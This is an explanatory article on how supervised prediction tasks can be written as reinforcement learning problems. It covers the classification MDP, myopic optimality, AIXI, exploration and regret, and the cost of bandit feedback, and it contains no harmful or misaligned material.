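# Supervised learning as agent-environment interaction: the construction and its safety-relevant assumptions

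## What are supervised learning and the agent-environment interface?

Supervised learning is machine learning from examples that come with their correct answers, as in character recognition and much credit scoring. In reinforcement learning, a program isn't given the answers. It acts, receives a number that scores what it did, and changes its behavior to earn higher numbers. Researchers usually describe reinforcement learning through the agent-environment interface, a protocol in which an agent receives observations and rewards from an environment and sends back actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), a standard textbook, treats the two kinds of learning as separate paradigms, but the protocol can also cover a prediction task if the prediction is counted as an action and scored.

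### Learning from labels

Handwritten digits are the usual teaching example. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, describes a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images, each showing one digit. An image is the *input*, x, represented as a list of 784 numbers, one for each of its 28 by 28 pixels, from 0 (white) to 255 (black). The *label*, y, is the correct output supplied with it, here a digit from 0 to 9. A *hypothesis*, h, is any rule that turns an image into a prediction, ŷ = h(x). The learning algorithm searches a class H of hypotheses, such as all neural networks of a certain shape, for one that predicts well.

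Defining "well" requires a *loss*, ℓ(ŷ, y), a number that measures how far the prediction ŷ is from the label y. The simplest choice is the 0/1 loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Many classifiers give a probability for each of the ten digits instead of a single answer. The common choice is then the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label. Suppose a classifier sees a sloppily written 9 and gives probability 0.6 to 4 and 0.3 to 9. Its top guess is wrong, so the 0/1 loss is 1. The log loss is −ln 0.3, or about 1.2. If the classifier had given probability 0.9 to 9, the log loss would have been about 0.1.

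A low loss on images already in hand is not the aim, since a program could get that by memorizing them. The aim is a low *expected loss* on fresh images:

L(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)], where the pair (x, y) comes from a distribution D.

Nobody knows D, the distribution of all the digits people might write. The algorithm therefore minimizes the average loss on the n examples it has, the *training set*, in the hope that this average is close to the average loss over D. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, call the difference between the two averages the generalization gap. They also point out that a small gap alone doesn't make a rule good. A rule that labels every image 0 has almost no gap, but it is wrong about nine times in ten on both training images and new ones.

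Researchers estimate the expected loss on a *test set*, which they keep out of training. MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. LeCun and his co-authors list test errors ranging from 12 percent for a plain linear classifier, published in 1998, to 0.23 percent for a committee of 35 neural networks, published in 2012.

All of this rests on the *i.i.d. assumption*: the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and the test examples come from that same distribution. With it one can prove things. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, show that if an algorithm picks the hypothesis with the lowest training loss out of a finite class H, and losses lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ its expected loss exceeds that of the best hypothesis in H by no more than

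√(2 ln(2|H|/δ) / n).

For a million candidate classifiers, 60,000 images and 95 percent confidence, this comes to about 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points of error. The figure does not depend on the number of possible images, which is enormous.

The history of MNIST shows what happens without the assumption. The digits came from NIST, the US standards agency, which had meant to train on one set and test on another. Census Bureau employees had written the training digits and high-school students the test digits, and the students' were much harder to read. A bad test score could then have reflected a poor classifier or merely a change of writers. So LeCun and colleagues mixed the sources, half and half, in both the training and the test set. They also made sure that no writer appeared in both. (Even so, independence holds only loosely. About 250 people wrote the 60,000 training images, and two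 sevens by the same hand look more alike than two sevens from strangers.)

The distribution D also determines which inputs matter. Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, observe that a training set carries information about where inputs come from as well as about their labels. For example, a program that learns to read ASCII characters encounters no Greek or Hebrew letters, and its training objective puts no weight on them. D does not depend on the classifier h, so the next image comes from the same distribution whatever h outputs for the current one.

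### The agent-environment loop

In reinforcement learning, what comes next generally does depend on what the learner did. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the interaction in a general form. Slightly simplified, step t goes like this:

1. The environment is in some state sₜ and sends the agent an *observation* oₜ.
2. The agent updates its memory with oₜ and chooses an *action* aₜ. The rule by which it chooses is its *policy*, π; π(a | o) is the probability of action a after observation o, for an agent that needs no memory.
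3. The environment moves to a new state sₜ₊₁, which may depend on aₜ, and the agent receives a *reward* rₜ, a single number.
4. The agent receives the next observation, oₜ₊₁, and the loop repeats.

The policy determines how the agent behaves, and the reward defines success. Whoever models the problem chooses the boundary between the agent and the environment.

Many tasks break up into *episodes*, runs of the loop that end in a terminal state, after which a new run begins. A game of chess is one episode. In Barto and Dietterich's version the reward is 0 after every move until the game ends, then 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A single reward is therefore a poor guide to whether a move was good. What the agent tries to maximize is the expected *return*, the sum of rewards from step t onward:

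Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁.

The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. Murphy describes two purposes for it. It keeps the discounted sum of rewards finite even when the interaction never ends, provided γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. It also favors reaching rewards sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. One can read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step, so γ = 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of roughly 20 steps.

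At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the agent is called *myopic*. *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia* (Barto, 1995) explains that such an agent cannot learn to arrange its surroundings to bring about later reward, and that taking an immediate reward may prevent it from getting a better one later. For example, a myopic chess player rewarded only at the end of the game would have no basis for choosing any move before the last.

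### States, partial views and contexts

The loop doesn't specify how the environment works. The most common model of the environment is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) and rewards R(s, a), usually with a discount factor. Its defining property is that the next state depends only on the current state and action. To continue a chess game, for example, one needs only the position on the board and a few facts such as whose turn it is, not the moves that led there. In an MDP the agent sees the state itself, so oₜ = sₜ. The *value* of a state under a policy, V^π(s), is the expected return from starting in s and following π.

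Often the agent can't see the state itself. In a *partially observed* MDP, or POMDP, the state still changes according to P(s′ | s, a), but the agent gets only an observation whose distribution depends on the state. In Murphy's example, an agent in a maze sees a door, but it could have the same view from several places, each requiring a different turn. It has to use its memory of earlier observations and moves to work out where it probably is. Computing the best policy for a POMDP exactly is usually infeasible, even for someone who knows all the probabilities.

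A *contextual bandit* simplifies the interaction in a different way. In each round, the agent sees a context xₜ, takes an action aₜ and learns the reward of that action. The next context comes from the same distribution whatever the agent did. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit, with a player who has to find out which of several levers pays best. In Murphy's example, a system chooses advertisements. The context is the web page a user is reading, the action is the ad, and the reward is a click. In the model, the choice of ad affects the click but not which page comes next. An ad may well influence what a real reader does later, but a contextual bandit can't represent that effect.

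The bandit problem is hard because the agent sees only the outcome of the action it chose. In Foster and Rakhlin's example, a doctor picks one treatment for each patient and sees how it went, but never sees how the others would have gone. This is *bandit feedback*. With *full information*, as in the digit classifier's case, the learner gets the correct label after each prediction and can work out from it what every other answer would have scored.

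### Instructive and evaluative feedback

A label is *instructive* feedback because it gives the right answer, and it is the same whatever the learner answered. A reward is *evaluative* feedback because it measures how good the learner's answer was. Suppose again that the classifier answers 4 to a sloppy 9. It learns from the label that the answer should have been 9, whereas it would learn from a reward of 0 only that 4 earned nothing. According to Barto, the error signal in supervised learning shows the learner which way to change its output, while an evaluation may give the size of an error but not which way to correct it.

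Barto and Dietterich illustrate this with a person trying to get mobile phone reception in an unfamiliar place. The person walks around, watching the signal bars or asking whether the other person can hear. From each reading, they learn how good the current spot is, but not where the best spot is or even which way to step next, so they have to keep moving. In a supervised version of the task, someone would give the learner the best spots for a number of sample neighborhoods, and the learner would have to work out the pattern.

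If a is a location and R(a) is the signal there, the goal is to find the location a* with the strongest signal. Barto and Dietterich contrast this with supervised learning in two ways. The walker chooses the locations, so they don't come from a fixed distribution. The walker also doesn't need to predict the signal everywhere, so a map of R that is badly wrong in most places is good enough if its peak is in the right spot. The walker learns by remembering the place that worked, going straight there next time, and building up a stock of such places over the months.

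They give a logical reason why search is needed. Someone looking for "Adam Smith" in a telephone directory can recognize the right entry from that entry alone, but a location is the best only in relation to the others, so one has to try the worse locations too.

### Exploration and regret

*Exploration* is trying an action to find out about it, and *exploitation* is using the action that looks best so far. A learner with evaluative feedback has to divide its steps between the two.

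Sutton and Barto measured how much this matters on 2,000 randomly generated bandit problems without contexts. Each problem had ten actions, whose average rewards were drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each reward had added noise of variance 1. A *greedy* learner, which always took the action with the best average so far, levelled off at a reward of about 1 per step, when the best possible was about 1.55. It found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the rest, its early samples of that action had been unlucky and it never tried the action again. Learners that picked an action at random one time in ten did better in the long run. But a learner that keeps exploring at that rate can choose the best action at most 91 percent of the time, because 10 percent of its choices are random and only a tenth of those land on the best action. Learners that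 explored one time in a hundred improved more slowly but would eventually overtake those that explored one time in ten.

The usual measure of such shortfalls is *regret*, the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed rule in a given class. Where there are rewards, the loss is the negative reward. The greedy learner's regret grew by about 0.55 per step once it had settled. In the phone example, the regret of standing at a is R(a*) − R(a), and Barto and Dietterich note that the walker cannot calculate it without knowing a*.

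Regret makes sense for labels as well. In *online learning*, examples arrive one at a time, the learner predicts each before seeing its label, and there need be no fixed distribution behind them. After T rounds with hypotheses h₁, …, h_T, the regret is

Σₜ ℓ(hₜ(xₜ), yₜ) − min over h in H of Σₜ ℓ(h(xₜ), yₜ).

Fitting past data as closely as possible works well for i.i.d. data but can fail badly here. Foster and Rakhlin give an example with two rules, "always 0" and "always 1", and labels that alternate 1, 0, 1, 0. A learner that follows whichever rule has done better so far, and breaks ties toward 0, is wrong in every round, while the better fixed rule is wrong only about half the time. Learners that mix the rules, giving more weight to those with lower past loss, can keep the average regret per round close to zero on any sequence, given enough rounds.

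None of this requires exploration, because the learner receives the label whatever it predicts. Foster and Rakhlin note that in online learning a prediction may influence which example comes next, but the learner still never has to choose between predicting well and gathering information. Whether a system affects its future data is therefore a separate question from whether its feedback depends on its action. The boundary between supervised and reinforcement learning is also blurred in active learning, where a supervised learner chooses which examples to learn from and so faces a version of the exploration problem. Barto and Dietterich acknowledge that researchers disagree about where to draw the lines.

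The choice of description could matter for safety because each description assumes something different about what a system can influence. In i.i.d. supervised learning, a prediction affects only its own loss. In a contextual bandit, an action also determines what feedback the learner receives. In an MDP, an action can also change every later state. If a real system has an influence that its description omits, an analysis based on that description will miss any harm caused by that influence.

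## How is a prediction task written as an agent-environment interaction?

In the agent-environment loop, each image the digit classifier receives is an observation, each digit it predicts is an action, and the reward depends on whether the prediction matches the label. The classifier stays the same. The loop also needs a rule for what comes after each prediction and a discount factor, neither of which was in the supervised description. These additions don't change which classifier is best, as long as predictions don't affect later inputs or what the learner finds out.

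### The classification MDP

Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2023), in *Optimal Interpretability-Performance Trade-off of Classification Trees with Black-Box Reinforcement Learning*, write out the construction in full. For a dataset of N inputs x₁, …, x_N, each with a label from one of K classes, the MDP has these parts:

- The states are the N training inputs.
- The actions are the K possible labels.
- The reward R(x, a) is +1 if a is the correct label of x, and −1 otherwise.
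- The next state is any of the N inputs, each with probability 1/N, whatever the current input and action.
- The discount factor γ is below 1.

A policy in this MDP maps inputs to labels, so it is a classifier. The state does not include the correct label, which is used only in the reward function. The interaction never ends because each image is followed by another.

Kohler and his co-authors state that a policy with the highest expected discounted return also has the highest accuracy. The proof is short. Let Q^π(x, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state x and following policy π afterwards. It equals the immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state:

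Q^π(x, a) = R(x, a) + γ · (1/N) Σⱼ V^π(xⱼ).

The sum runs over all the training inputs with equal weights, so it depends on neither x nor a. Write V̄ for this average value:

Q^π(x, a) = R(x, a) + γV̄.

Adding the same constant to every action's score does not change which score is highest, so the best action for every γ from 0 up to 1 is the one with the highest immediate reward, which is the correct label. The best policy is therefore myopic even when the discount factor gives the future a lot of weight. A correct label is worth exactly 2 more than a wrong one whether γ is 0 or 0.99.

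The same equation gives the size of V̄. Averaging it over the inputs and the policy's own actions yields V̄ = r̄ + γV̄, where r̄ is the average reward per step. A classifier with accuracy p earns +1 a fraction p of the time and −1 otherwise, so r̄ = 2p − 1 and

V̄ = (2p − 1) / (1 − γ).

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a classifier that is right 75 percent of the time has an average value of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and a perfect one has 10. Guessing at random among ten digits gives −8. The value of a single state varies a little around the average. For the 75 percent classifier, it is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 at an image it gets right and 3.5 at one it gets wrong. Raising γ to 0.99 multiplies all the averages by ten but doesn't change their order. The formula ranks classifiers by accuracy at any discount factor, even when no available classifier gets every image right and the learner has to get some images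 wrong to get others right.

This accuracy is accuracy on the training set, because the MDP has no other states. One can instead define the states as all possible images and draw each next state from the distribution D. The proof still holds, with an average over D in place of the sum. However, the learner still has only a sample from D, so the generalization gap remains.

Barto and Dietterich give the recipe for other losses: turn the loss into a reward, with smaller losses mapping to larger rewards. The simplest choice is R = −ℓ(a, y), which makes the average value −L(h)/(1 − γ), so that the highest value goes with the lowest expected loss. Other mappings need some care when labels are noisy. Suppose the same input has the label 0 two times in three and the label 9 one time in three. If the reward is minus the squared error, the best prediction is the mean, 3. If it is minus the absolute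 error, the best prediction is the median, 0. Both rewards fall as the squared error rises, but they favor different predictors. (The 0/1 loss avoids this because it takes only two values. Any pair of rewards that puts right answers above wrong ones picks out the same classifier.)

The myopia proof does not require the full i.i.d. assumption. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, describes an environment as a function from the whole history of observations and actions to a distribution over the next observation. In classification this function ignores the history, which is a stronger condition than the defining property of an MDP. The proof still holds if the next input depends on the current one but not on the action, so that P(x′ | x, a) = P(x′ | x). The future term may then differ between inputs, but at any given input it is the same for all actions, so the best prediction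 is still the one with the highest immediate reward. The proof therefore applies to a classifier that labels shuffled photographs and also to one that labels successive frames of a video, even though the frames are far from independent. It fails if predictions affect later inputs, as they can when a classifier accepts or rejects people. Cano Córdoba keeps the full dependence on history for that case.

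### Prediction inside a general agent model

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) fits prediction into a model more general than the MDP. In cycle k, the agent outputs an action aₖ, and the environment returns a reward rₖ and an observation oₖ, whose probabilities may depend on everything that has happened so far. An agent that knows these probabilities chooses its actions to maximize the expected sum of rewards up to a final cycle m. The model has no discount factor, so how far ahead the agent looks depends on m.

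The simplest prediction task in this model is a sequence of bits z₁, z₂, …, in which the probability of each bit may depend on all the earlier ones. The action aₖ is a prediction of zₖ, and the reward is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. Hutter leaves the observation empty because the agent can work out the true bit from its prediction and the reward, so including the bit would only complicate the notation. For example, if the agent predicted 1 and received a reward of 0, the bit was 0.

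Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, an earlier account of the same model, proves that the agent should always predict the more probable bit, however distant the last cycle is. Suppose the next bit is 1 with probability p. If the agent predicts 1, it gets a reward with probability p and then knows that the bit was 1; otherwise it gets nothing and knows that the bit was 0. If it predicts 0, the rewards swap places, but it still finds out that the bit was 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p. Let V₁ and V₀ be the best expected future reward after a 1 and after a 0. Then the expected future reward is

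pV₁ + (1 − p)V₀

whichever bit the agent predicts. Only the immediate reward differs, p for predicting 1 and 1 − p for predicting 0, so greedy prediction is optimal. Hutter makes this rigorous by induction backwards from cycle m. The agent's total expected reward comes out as m minus the smallest expected number of errors that any predictor could achieve.

That result applies to an agent that knows the probabilities. Hutter's AIXI, an idealized and uncomputable agent, doesn't know them and instead uses a mixture of all computable environments, with more weight on those that have shorter programs. In this mixture, a right prediction of 1 and a wrong prediction of 0 no longer count as exactly the same evidence, so the proof fails. Hutter proved only that, for a computable sequence and an agent that maximizes the next reward alone, the number of errors is at most about 2^K, where K is the length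 in bits of the shortest program that produces the sequence. For a 20-bit program, this allows about a million errors, up to a constant factor. Hutter suspected that the number grows only in proportion to K but had no proof. The translation therefore preserves the best predictions when the probabilities are known, but it doesn't guarantee that a general-purpose agent will learn to make them as quickly as a specialized predictor would.

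Supervised learning from examples needs a fuller observation. Before each action, Hutter's agent sees a pair (z, v), in which z is an input and v is either a correct answer or a question mark. It then gives an answer of its own and receives 1 if the answer is correct for z and 0 if not. An input may have several correct answers: a small red square is small, red and square. In Hutter's chess example, the teacher shows the agent positions together with sensible moves, then presents a position with a question mark and scores the agent's move. For simplicity, Hutter has the agent answer even when v already contains the answer, in which case it need only copy. The labels thus reach the agent as observations, before it acts, whereas in the classification MDP they are hidden inside the reward function. (Hutter argues that this makes learning much faster.)

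Hutter treats both sequence prediction and classification as passive problems, in which the agent's output affects the reward but not the true sequence, and says that greedy choices are enough for both. But when a question mark replaces the label and there are more than two possible answers, the argument about bits does not carry over unchanged, because the agent can no longer infer the right answer from a reward of 0. What it learns then depends on its guess, unless a later observation supplies the label.

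### Where greedy choices fail

Hutter shows how much this can matter with a small function minimization problem. An unknown function f assigns one of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 to each of two points, 0 and 1. All 16 such functions are equally likely. In each cycle the agent chooses a point, sees the value of f there, and receives that value as its loss. At first both points have an expected loss of 2.5, and the agent breaks the tie by choosing point 0. Suppose it finds that f(0) = 2. The expected loss at point 1 is still 2.5, so a greedy agent chooses point 0 in every later cycle and never finds out whether f(1) is 1, which has a probability of one in four.

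It is easy to work out when a look at point 1 would pay. With n cycles left, staying put costs 2n. Trying point 1 costs 2.5 on average in the first cycle, after which the agent can keep to the better point, at an average cost of ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 2 = 1.75. The comparison is

2.5 + 1.75(n − 1) < 2n,

which holds when n is greater than 3. With ten cycles left, for example, exploring costs 18.25 on average and staying costs 20. Hutter derives a general condition that gives the same threshold, and also considers an agent for which only the last output counts. That agent has nothing to lose by exploring in the meantime, so it does best to try a new point every time until it has to commit itself.

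In the minimization problem, the agent's choice of points doesn't change f, but it does affect what the agent learns about f. The myopia proof for the classification MDP compares actions under a given reward function, so it doesn't show that an agent can be greedy while it is still learning that function. An agent predicting the next bit can be greedy because its prediction affects neither the sequence nor what the agent learns about it.

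### When one prediction takes several actions

In a third kind of problem, the inputs are fixed and the labels may be known, but the agent has to take several actions before it can answer. *Text Classification* (Dulac-Arnold, Denoyer and Gallinari, 2011) describes an agent that sorts documents by topic as it reads them sentence by sentence. The state consists of the document, the position of the current sentence, and the topics assigned so far. The agent can move to the next sentence, assign a topic, or stop. Given a four-sentence article about cocoa, it might read two sentences, assign the topic "cocoa", read one more and stop. The reward is 0 until the episode ends. If each document has exactly one topic, assigning a topic ends the episode, with a reward of 1 if the topic is right and 0 if it is wrong. If a document can have several topics, the final reward is an F1 score, which missing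 and superfluous topics both lower.

In this MDP, actions affect later states because moving on changes which sentences the agent has seen. A myopic agent would have no reason to read, since reading never earns an immediate reward.

Dulac-Arnold and his co-authors compared the sequential reader with a support vector machine, a standard classifier that took in each whole document at once. On three collections with one topic per document, the two did about equally well when training data were plentiful. With only 1 or 5 percent of the documents for training, the sequential reader was better by 1 to 10 percent, depending on the collection. It read less as its training set grew. On a collection of Reuters news stories, with 30 percent of the documents for training, it read 41 percent of each document on average, reading very little of most documents and all of a few. On the one collection with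 several topics per document, it read everything and did worse than the standard classifier when there was a lot of training data. The researchers tuned both methods by hand and reported the best results for each, so small differences between them mean little.

The reward includes no penalty for reading, so the early stopping probably comes from the training method. This method starts from a random point in a document, tries each possible action, and then follows the current policy until the episode ends. It labels the actions that lead to the lowest final loss as good, and trains an ordinary classifier to tell good actions from bad ones. If answering now and reading on both lead to the right topic, both are labeled good, so training does not favor reading on.

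Kohler and colleagues extend the classification MDP so that the reward also depends on how much information the agent gathers. The agent starts each example with only the information that every feature lies between 0 and 1. It can then test whether a given feature is above some threshold, which narrows that feature's range, or predict a label, which gives a reward of 1 if correct and −1 if wrong and moves on to a new example. Each test gives a fixed reward ζ, which must be less than the reward for a correct label. If the policy depends only on the known ranges, it amounts to a decision tree, with a test at each branching point and a label at each leaf. The aim is a tree small enough for people to read, and ζ sets how much an extra test must improve accuracy to be worth making.

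The discount factor now affects which policy is best. Take two equally likely labels and two questions whose answers settle the label together but reveal nothing separately, and let each question cost 0.1. Guessing at once is worth 0 on average. Asking both questions and then answering correctly is worth

−0.1 − 0.1γ + γ²

per example, which is positive only if γ is above about 0.37. A more short-sighted agent would do best to guess.

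Rewarding questions also creates a failure that was impossible in the original supervised task, which had no option of putting off the answer. In one test, Kohler's team set ζ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, so a question brought a positive reward, but a smaller one than a correct label. An agent that asks two questions before each correct answer receives a long-run reward of about 66.5. One that asks questions forever and never classifies anything receives 50, which is more than it would get by asking two questions and then guessing at random. Kohler and colleagues warn that keeping ζ below 1 is not enough to stop learning algorithms from ending up with this behavior, and in a later version they capped the number of questions in a row.

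### Converting in each direction

Barto and Dietterich doubt that anyone would want to turn a supervised task into a reinforcement learning task, since the result is a harder problem. Kohler and colleagues' decision-tree experiments support this view. They created five tasks, each with 16 data points, two features and a perfect tree only two questions deep, and ran two versions of CUSTARD, an existing reinforcement learning algorithm designed for such problems, five times on each task. Neither version found the best tree consistently. One difficulty was that the policy could use only the known ranges and not the example itself, which makes the problem partially observed. Kohler and colleagues then proved that solving a fully observed problem is enough. For plain classification, the conversion removes the label and adds a discount factor that has no effect, but it can still be worthwhile when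 the task involves a sequence of choices, as reading and questioning do.

Barto and Dietterich hold that there is no general conversion in the other direction. Supervised learning could fit a function h to pairs of actions and rewards, but h only has to peak at the right action, as in the phone signal example. Requiring h to rank any two actions in the same order as their rewards would be more useful than requiring a small average error. They say this is a solvable optimization problem but isn't equivalent to supervised learning.

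In a sequential task, an agent also has to deal with the consequences of its own mistakes. Barto and Dietterich give the example of a program that learns to steer a car by copying a good human driver. The driver's record pairs each position on the road with the right steering action, so it looks like an ordinary labeled dataset. Suppose the program is right 99.99 percent of the time on such positions. At ten decisions a second, it will make a mistake about every 17 minutes. One mistake may put the right-hand wheels off the road, where the human driver never was, so the program has no examples of what to do and may crash. A low error rate on the driver's distribution of positions therefore doesn't guarantee a low error rate on the distribution that the program's own steering produces. Reinforcement learning can teach a program to keep away from the edge because being near it is risky.

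Langford and Zadrozny (2005), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning Performance to Classification Performance*, nevertheless reduce reinforcement learning to classification, in a precise sense. For a task with T steps they set up T classification problems, one after another. In the problem for step t, the input is the history up to that point, as the classifiers for the earlier steps have produced it, and the possible labels are the actions. The score of an action is the expected total reward from then on if the agent takes it and plays optimally ever after. Each classifier cₜ has a regret, the expected reward it loses compared with the best choice at its step. Together the T classifiers make up a policy π, and

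regret(π) = regret(c₁) + regret(c₂) + … + regret(c_T).

The proof starts with the optimal policy and replaces its steps with the learned classifiers one at a time, beginning with the first. After t replacements, the agent uses learned classifiers for t steps and acts optimally for the rest. Each replacement changes the choice at a single step, so the expected reward lost is exactly that classifier's regret. After T replacements, the policy is entirely learned, and its total regret is the sum of the classifiers' regrets. For example, ten classifiers with a regret of 0.2 each make a policy with a regret of 2. The result does not require the Markov property or fully observed states, and it does not depend on the number of states.

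It also deals with the steering problem, at least in theory. Each classifier's regret measures how well it does in the situations that the earlier classifiers lead to, including any with two wheels on the grass. With ordinary binary classifiers, which are scored only on right and wrong answers, the equality becomes a much looser upper bound that contains square roots. With ten steps, a regret of 0.01 for each binary classifier, and action costs that sum to 1 at each step, the bound is 4 × 10 × √0.01 = 4.

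The reduction does not contradict Barto and Dietterich, because it relates classification performance to reinforcement learning performance without providing anything to learn from. Scoring an action correctly requires knowing how much reward would follow under optimal play, and finding that out is most of the original problem. Langford and Zadrozny did not claim that reinforcement learning is classification, and they left open how to trace later rewards back to earlier actions, how to explore, and where the training sets should come from. They also noted that training the early classifiers as if all later play will be perfect is not ideal, because later play will have errors.

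They suggested some sources of examples. A simulator can answer questions about what would happen after any action, and an agent that can return to its starting point can try again. A human expert can guide the agent, but the work grows with the square of the number of steps. With 100 steps, ten actions and 1,000 examples per step, the expert would have to give roughly 100 million pieces of guidance. Sometimes there are no suitable examples. They point out that if an agent is making its first trip abroad, it is hard to regard any of its past experience as coming from the distribution it now faces.

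## What information is lost when a label becomes a reward?

A label identifies which of the ten digits was right, while a right-or-wrong reward shows only whether the classifier's answer was right. Information theory measures the difference in *bits*. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In general, learning that an event with probability p has happened gives log₂(1/p) bits.

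If all ten digits are equally likely, seeing the label gives log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. Now suppose the classifier guesses at random and learns only whether it was right. One time in ten it was, and it gains the full 3.32 bits because it now knows the label. Nine times in ten it was wrong, which rules out a single digit and gives log₂(10/9), or 0.15 bits. The average is

0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15 ≈ 0.47 bits,

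about a seventh of what the label gives.

The amount of information lost depends on the number of labels. With two labels, nothing is lost, because a wrong answer identifies the right one. With 10,000 equally likely labels, seeing the label gives 13.3 bits, while learning whether a random guess is right gives about 0.0015 bits on average. The loss also depends on what the classifier already knows. If the classifier that gives probability 0.6 to 4 and 0.3 to 9 spreads the rest evenly over the other eight digits, and these probabilities are accurate, then seeing the label gives 1.6 bits on average and learning whether 4 is right gives 0.97. Rewards are least informative at the start of training, when guesses are rarely right.

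### Learning a relation from examples or from rewards

Hutter's general agent can receive labels inside its observations, so we can compare labels with rewards over a whole course of learning. Let R be the relation the agent has to learn, which is the set of all correct input-answer pairs. Its *description length*, K(R), is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes it. In one of Hutter's examples, R pairs each of 18 objects with its size, color and shape.

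Suppose the agent sees examples, such as a small red square together with the word "red". It explains its observations with programs and gives shorter programs more weight. Once it has seen enough pairs, the shortest programs that reproduce them contain the relation R in some form, because using R shortens the description of the pairs. This happens whatever rewards the agent gets. The agent still has to learn to answer when it sees a question mark, but that takes only a small extra program, which reads the input and looks up a matching answer in R. That program doesn't grow with R, so the rewards need to supply only a fixed number of bits.

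If the agent sees only inputs with question marks, its observations contain no information about R, so the rewards must supply about K(R) bits. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit, so the agent needs at least K(R) cycles, and usually many more, since nearly all the early rewards are 0. For a relation of 10,000 bits, the agent needs at least 10,000 rewards, or about 21,000 if each carries 0.47 bits. About 3,000 labels at 3.32 bits each could supply the same information.

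Hutter offers this as motivation, not as a theorem. It assumes that the examples are independent draws and that the agent's outputs don't interfere with describing them. A teacher can also make rewards more informative. For chess, Hutter suggests grading every move and adjusting the standard as the agent improves, so that about half its moves count as good. Each reward then carries close to one bit, the most a two-valued reward can carry. To give more feedback, the teacher has to show the agent good moves.

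The same shortage of information explains Hutter's exponential error bound for AIXI. AIXI builds on Solomonoff induction, which predicts a sequence using a weighted mixture of programs and sees each bit after predicting it. If a program of K(z) bits produces the sequence z, Solomonoff induction makes a number of errors roughly proportional to K(z), because each error eliminates about half of the remaining programs by weight. For AIXI, which learns from rewards, Hutter could show only that each error eliminates at least one program of length up to about K(z). There are about 2^K(z) such programs, so the bound is exponential in K(z). Hutter conjectures that the true number of errors is only proportional to K(z), based on the similarity of the two prediction formulas and the lack of a known counterexample.

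With more than two symbols, the number of errors can in fact grow exponentially with K(z). *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) considers a sequence that repeats one symbol forever, drawn from a very large set. A predictor that sees the first symbol should soon expect it again. A predictor told only whether each guess was right has to try the symbols one by one, and in the worst case it tries every wrong symbol first. For a typical symbol from a set of 1,024, K(z) is about 10 bits and the number of errors can reach 1,023. The paper also gives an example in which each symbol is a color image of 512 by 512 pixels. A random image of that size takes about 6.3 million bits to describe, so a predictor that can learn it from a single viewing would have no realistic chance of guessing it from rewards.

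This doesn't refute Hutter's conjecture, which was about bits. Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) still listed as open whether AIXI predicts sequences as well as Solomonoff induction. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gave a partly negative answer. Program lengths depend on the choice of programming language, and without assumptions about that choice, AIXI isn't guaranteed to succeed at every sequence prediction task. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take, so a bad initial belief about an untried action can persist. The 2^K(z) bound still holds for an agent that maximizes only the next reward. Adding exploration can help, according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). Solomonoff induction doesn't need to explore, because it receives the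 next symbol whatever it predicted.

### The price in mistakes

AIXI is uncomputable, but theorists have also worked out how much worse ordinary learners do without the missing information. In *bandit multiclass classification*, a learner sees an input in each of T rounds, predicts one of K labels (K on its own means the number of labels from here on), and finds out only whether it was right. *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification* (Erez, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an image classifier with more than 10,000 possible labels and a human rater who sees each image and its predicted label and says whether the label is correct. This is much easier for the rater than finding the right label in a list of 10,000.

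Bandit feedback hurts a learner most when the correct label for one image doesn't help with any other. Suppose the class of rules H contains every possible labeling of some set of images. With full information, a learner makes at most one mistake on each image, however often it returns. With bandit feedback, the learner must try the K labels one by one, which takes (K − 1)/2 mistakes per image on average, or 4.5 for ten digits. Daniely and Halbertal (2013), in *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification*, proved that no class does much worse than this. If some rule in H is perfect, bandit feedback multiplies the number of mistakes by at most 8K log K. If no rule is perfect, it multiplies the regret by at most about √K. Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2024), in *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification*, removed the logarithm from the first factor for learners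 that may choose at random.

Those are worst cases over all classes. For a particular finite class with |H| rules, the regret with full information grows roughly as √(T log|H|). The best general bound for bandit feedback was √(KT log|H|), which is larger by a factor of √K. Nobody knew whether that factor was necessary when each input has only one right label, because the existing lower bounds relied on inputs with many right labels. Erez and colleagues settled the question. Up to logarithmic factors, the lowest regret that any learner can guarantee is

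min(|H| + √T, √(KT log|H|)).

Suppose there are K = 10,000 labels and T = 1,000,000 rounds, ignoring logarithms. With full information, the regret is about √T = 1,000. With bandit feedback and a class of 100 rules, it is about 1,100, so the missing labels add little regret. The regret grows with the size of the class until |H| reaches about √(KT), or 100,000 rules, and then stays at about 100,000. At that level, the learner is wrong on an extra 10 percent of rounds, compared with an extra 0.1 percent under full information.

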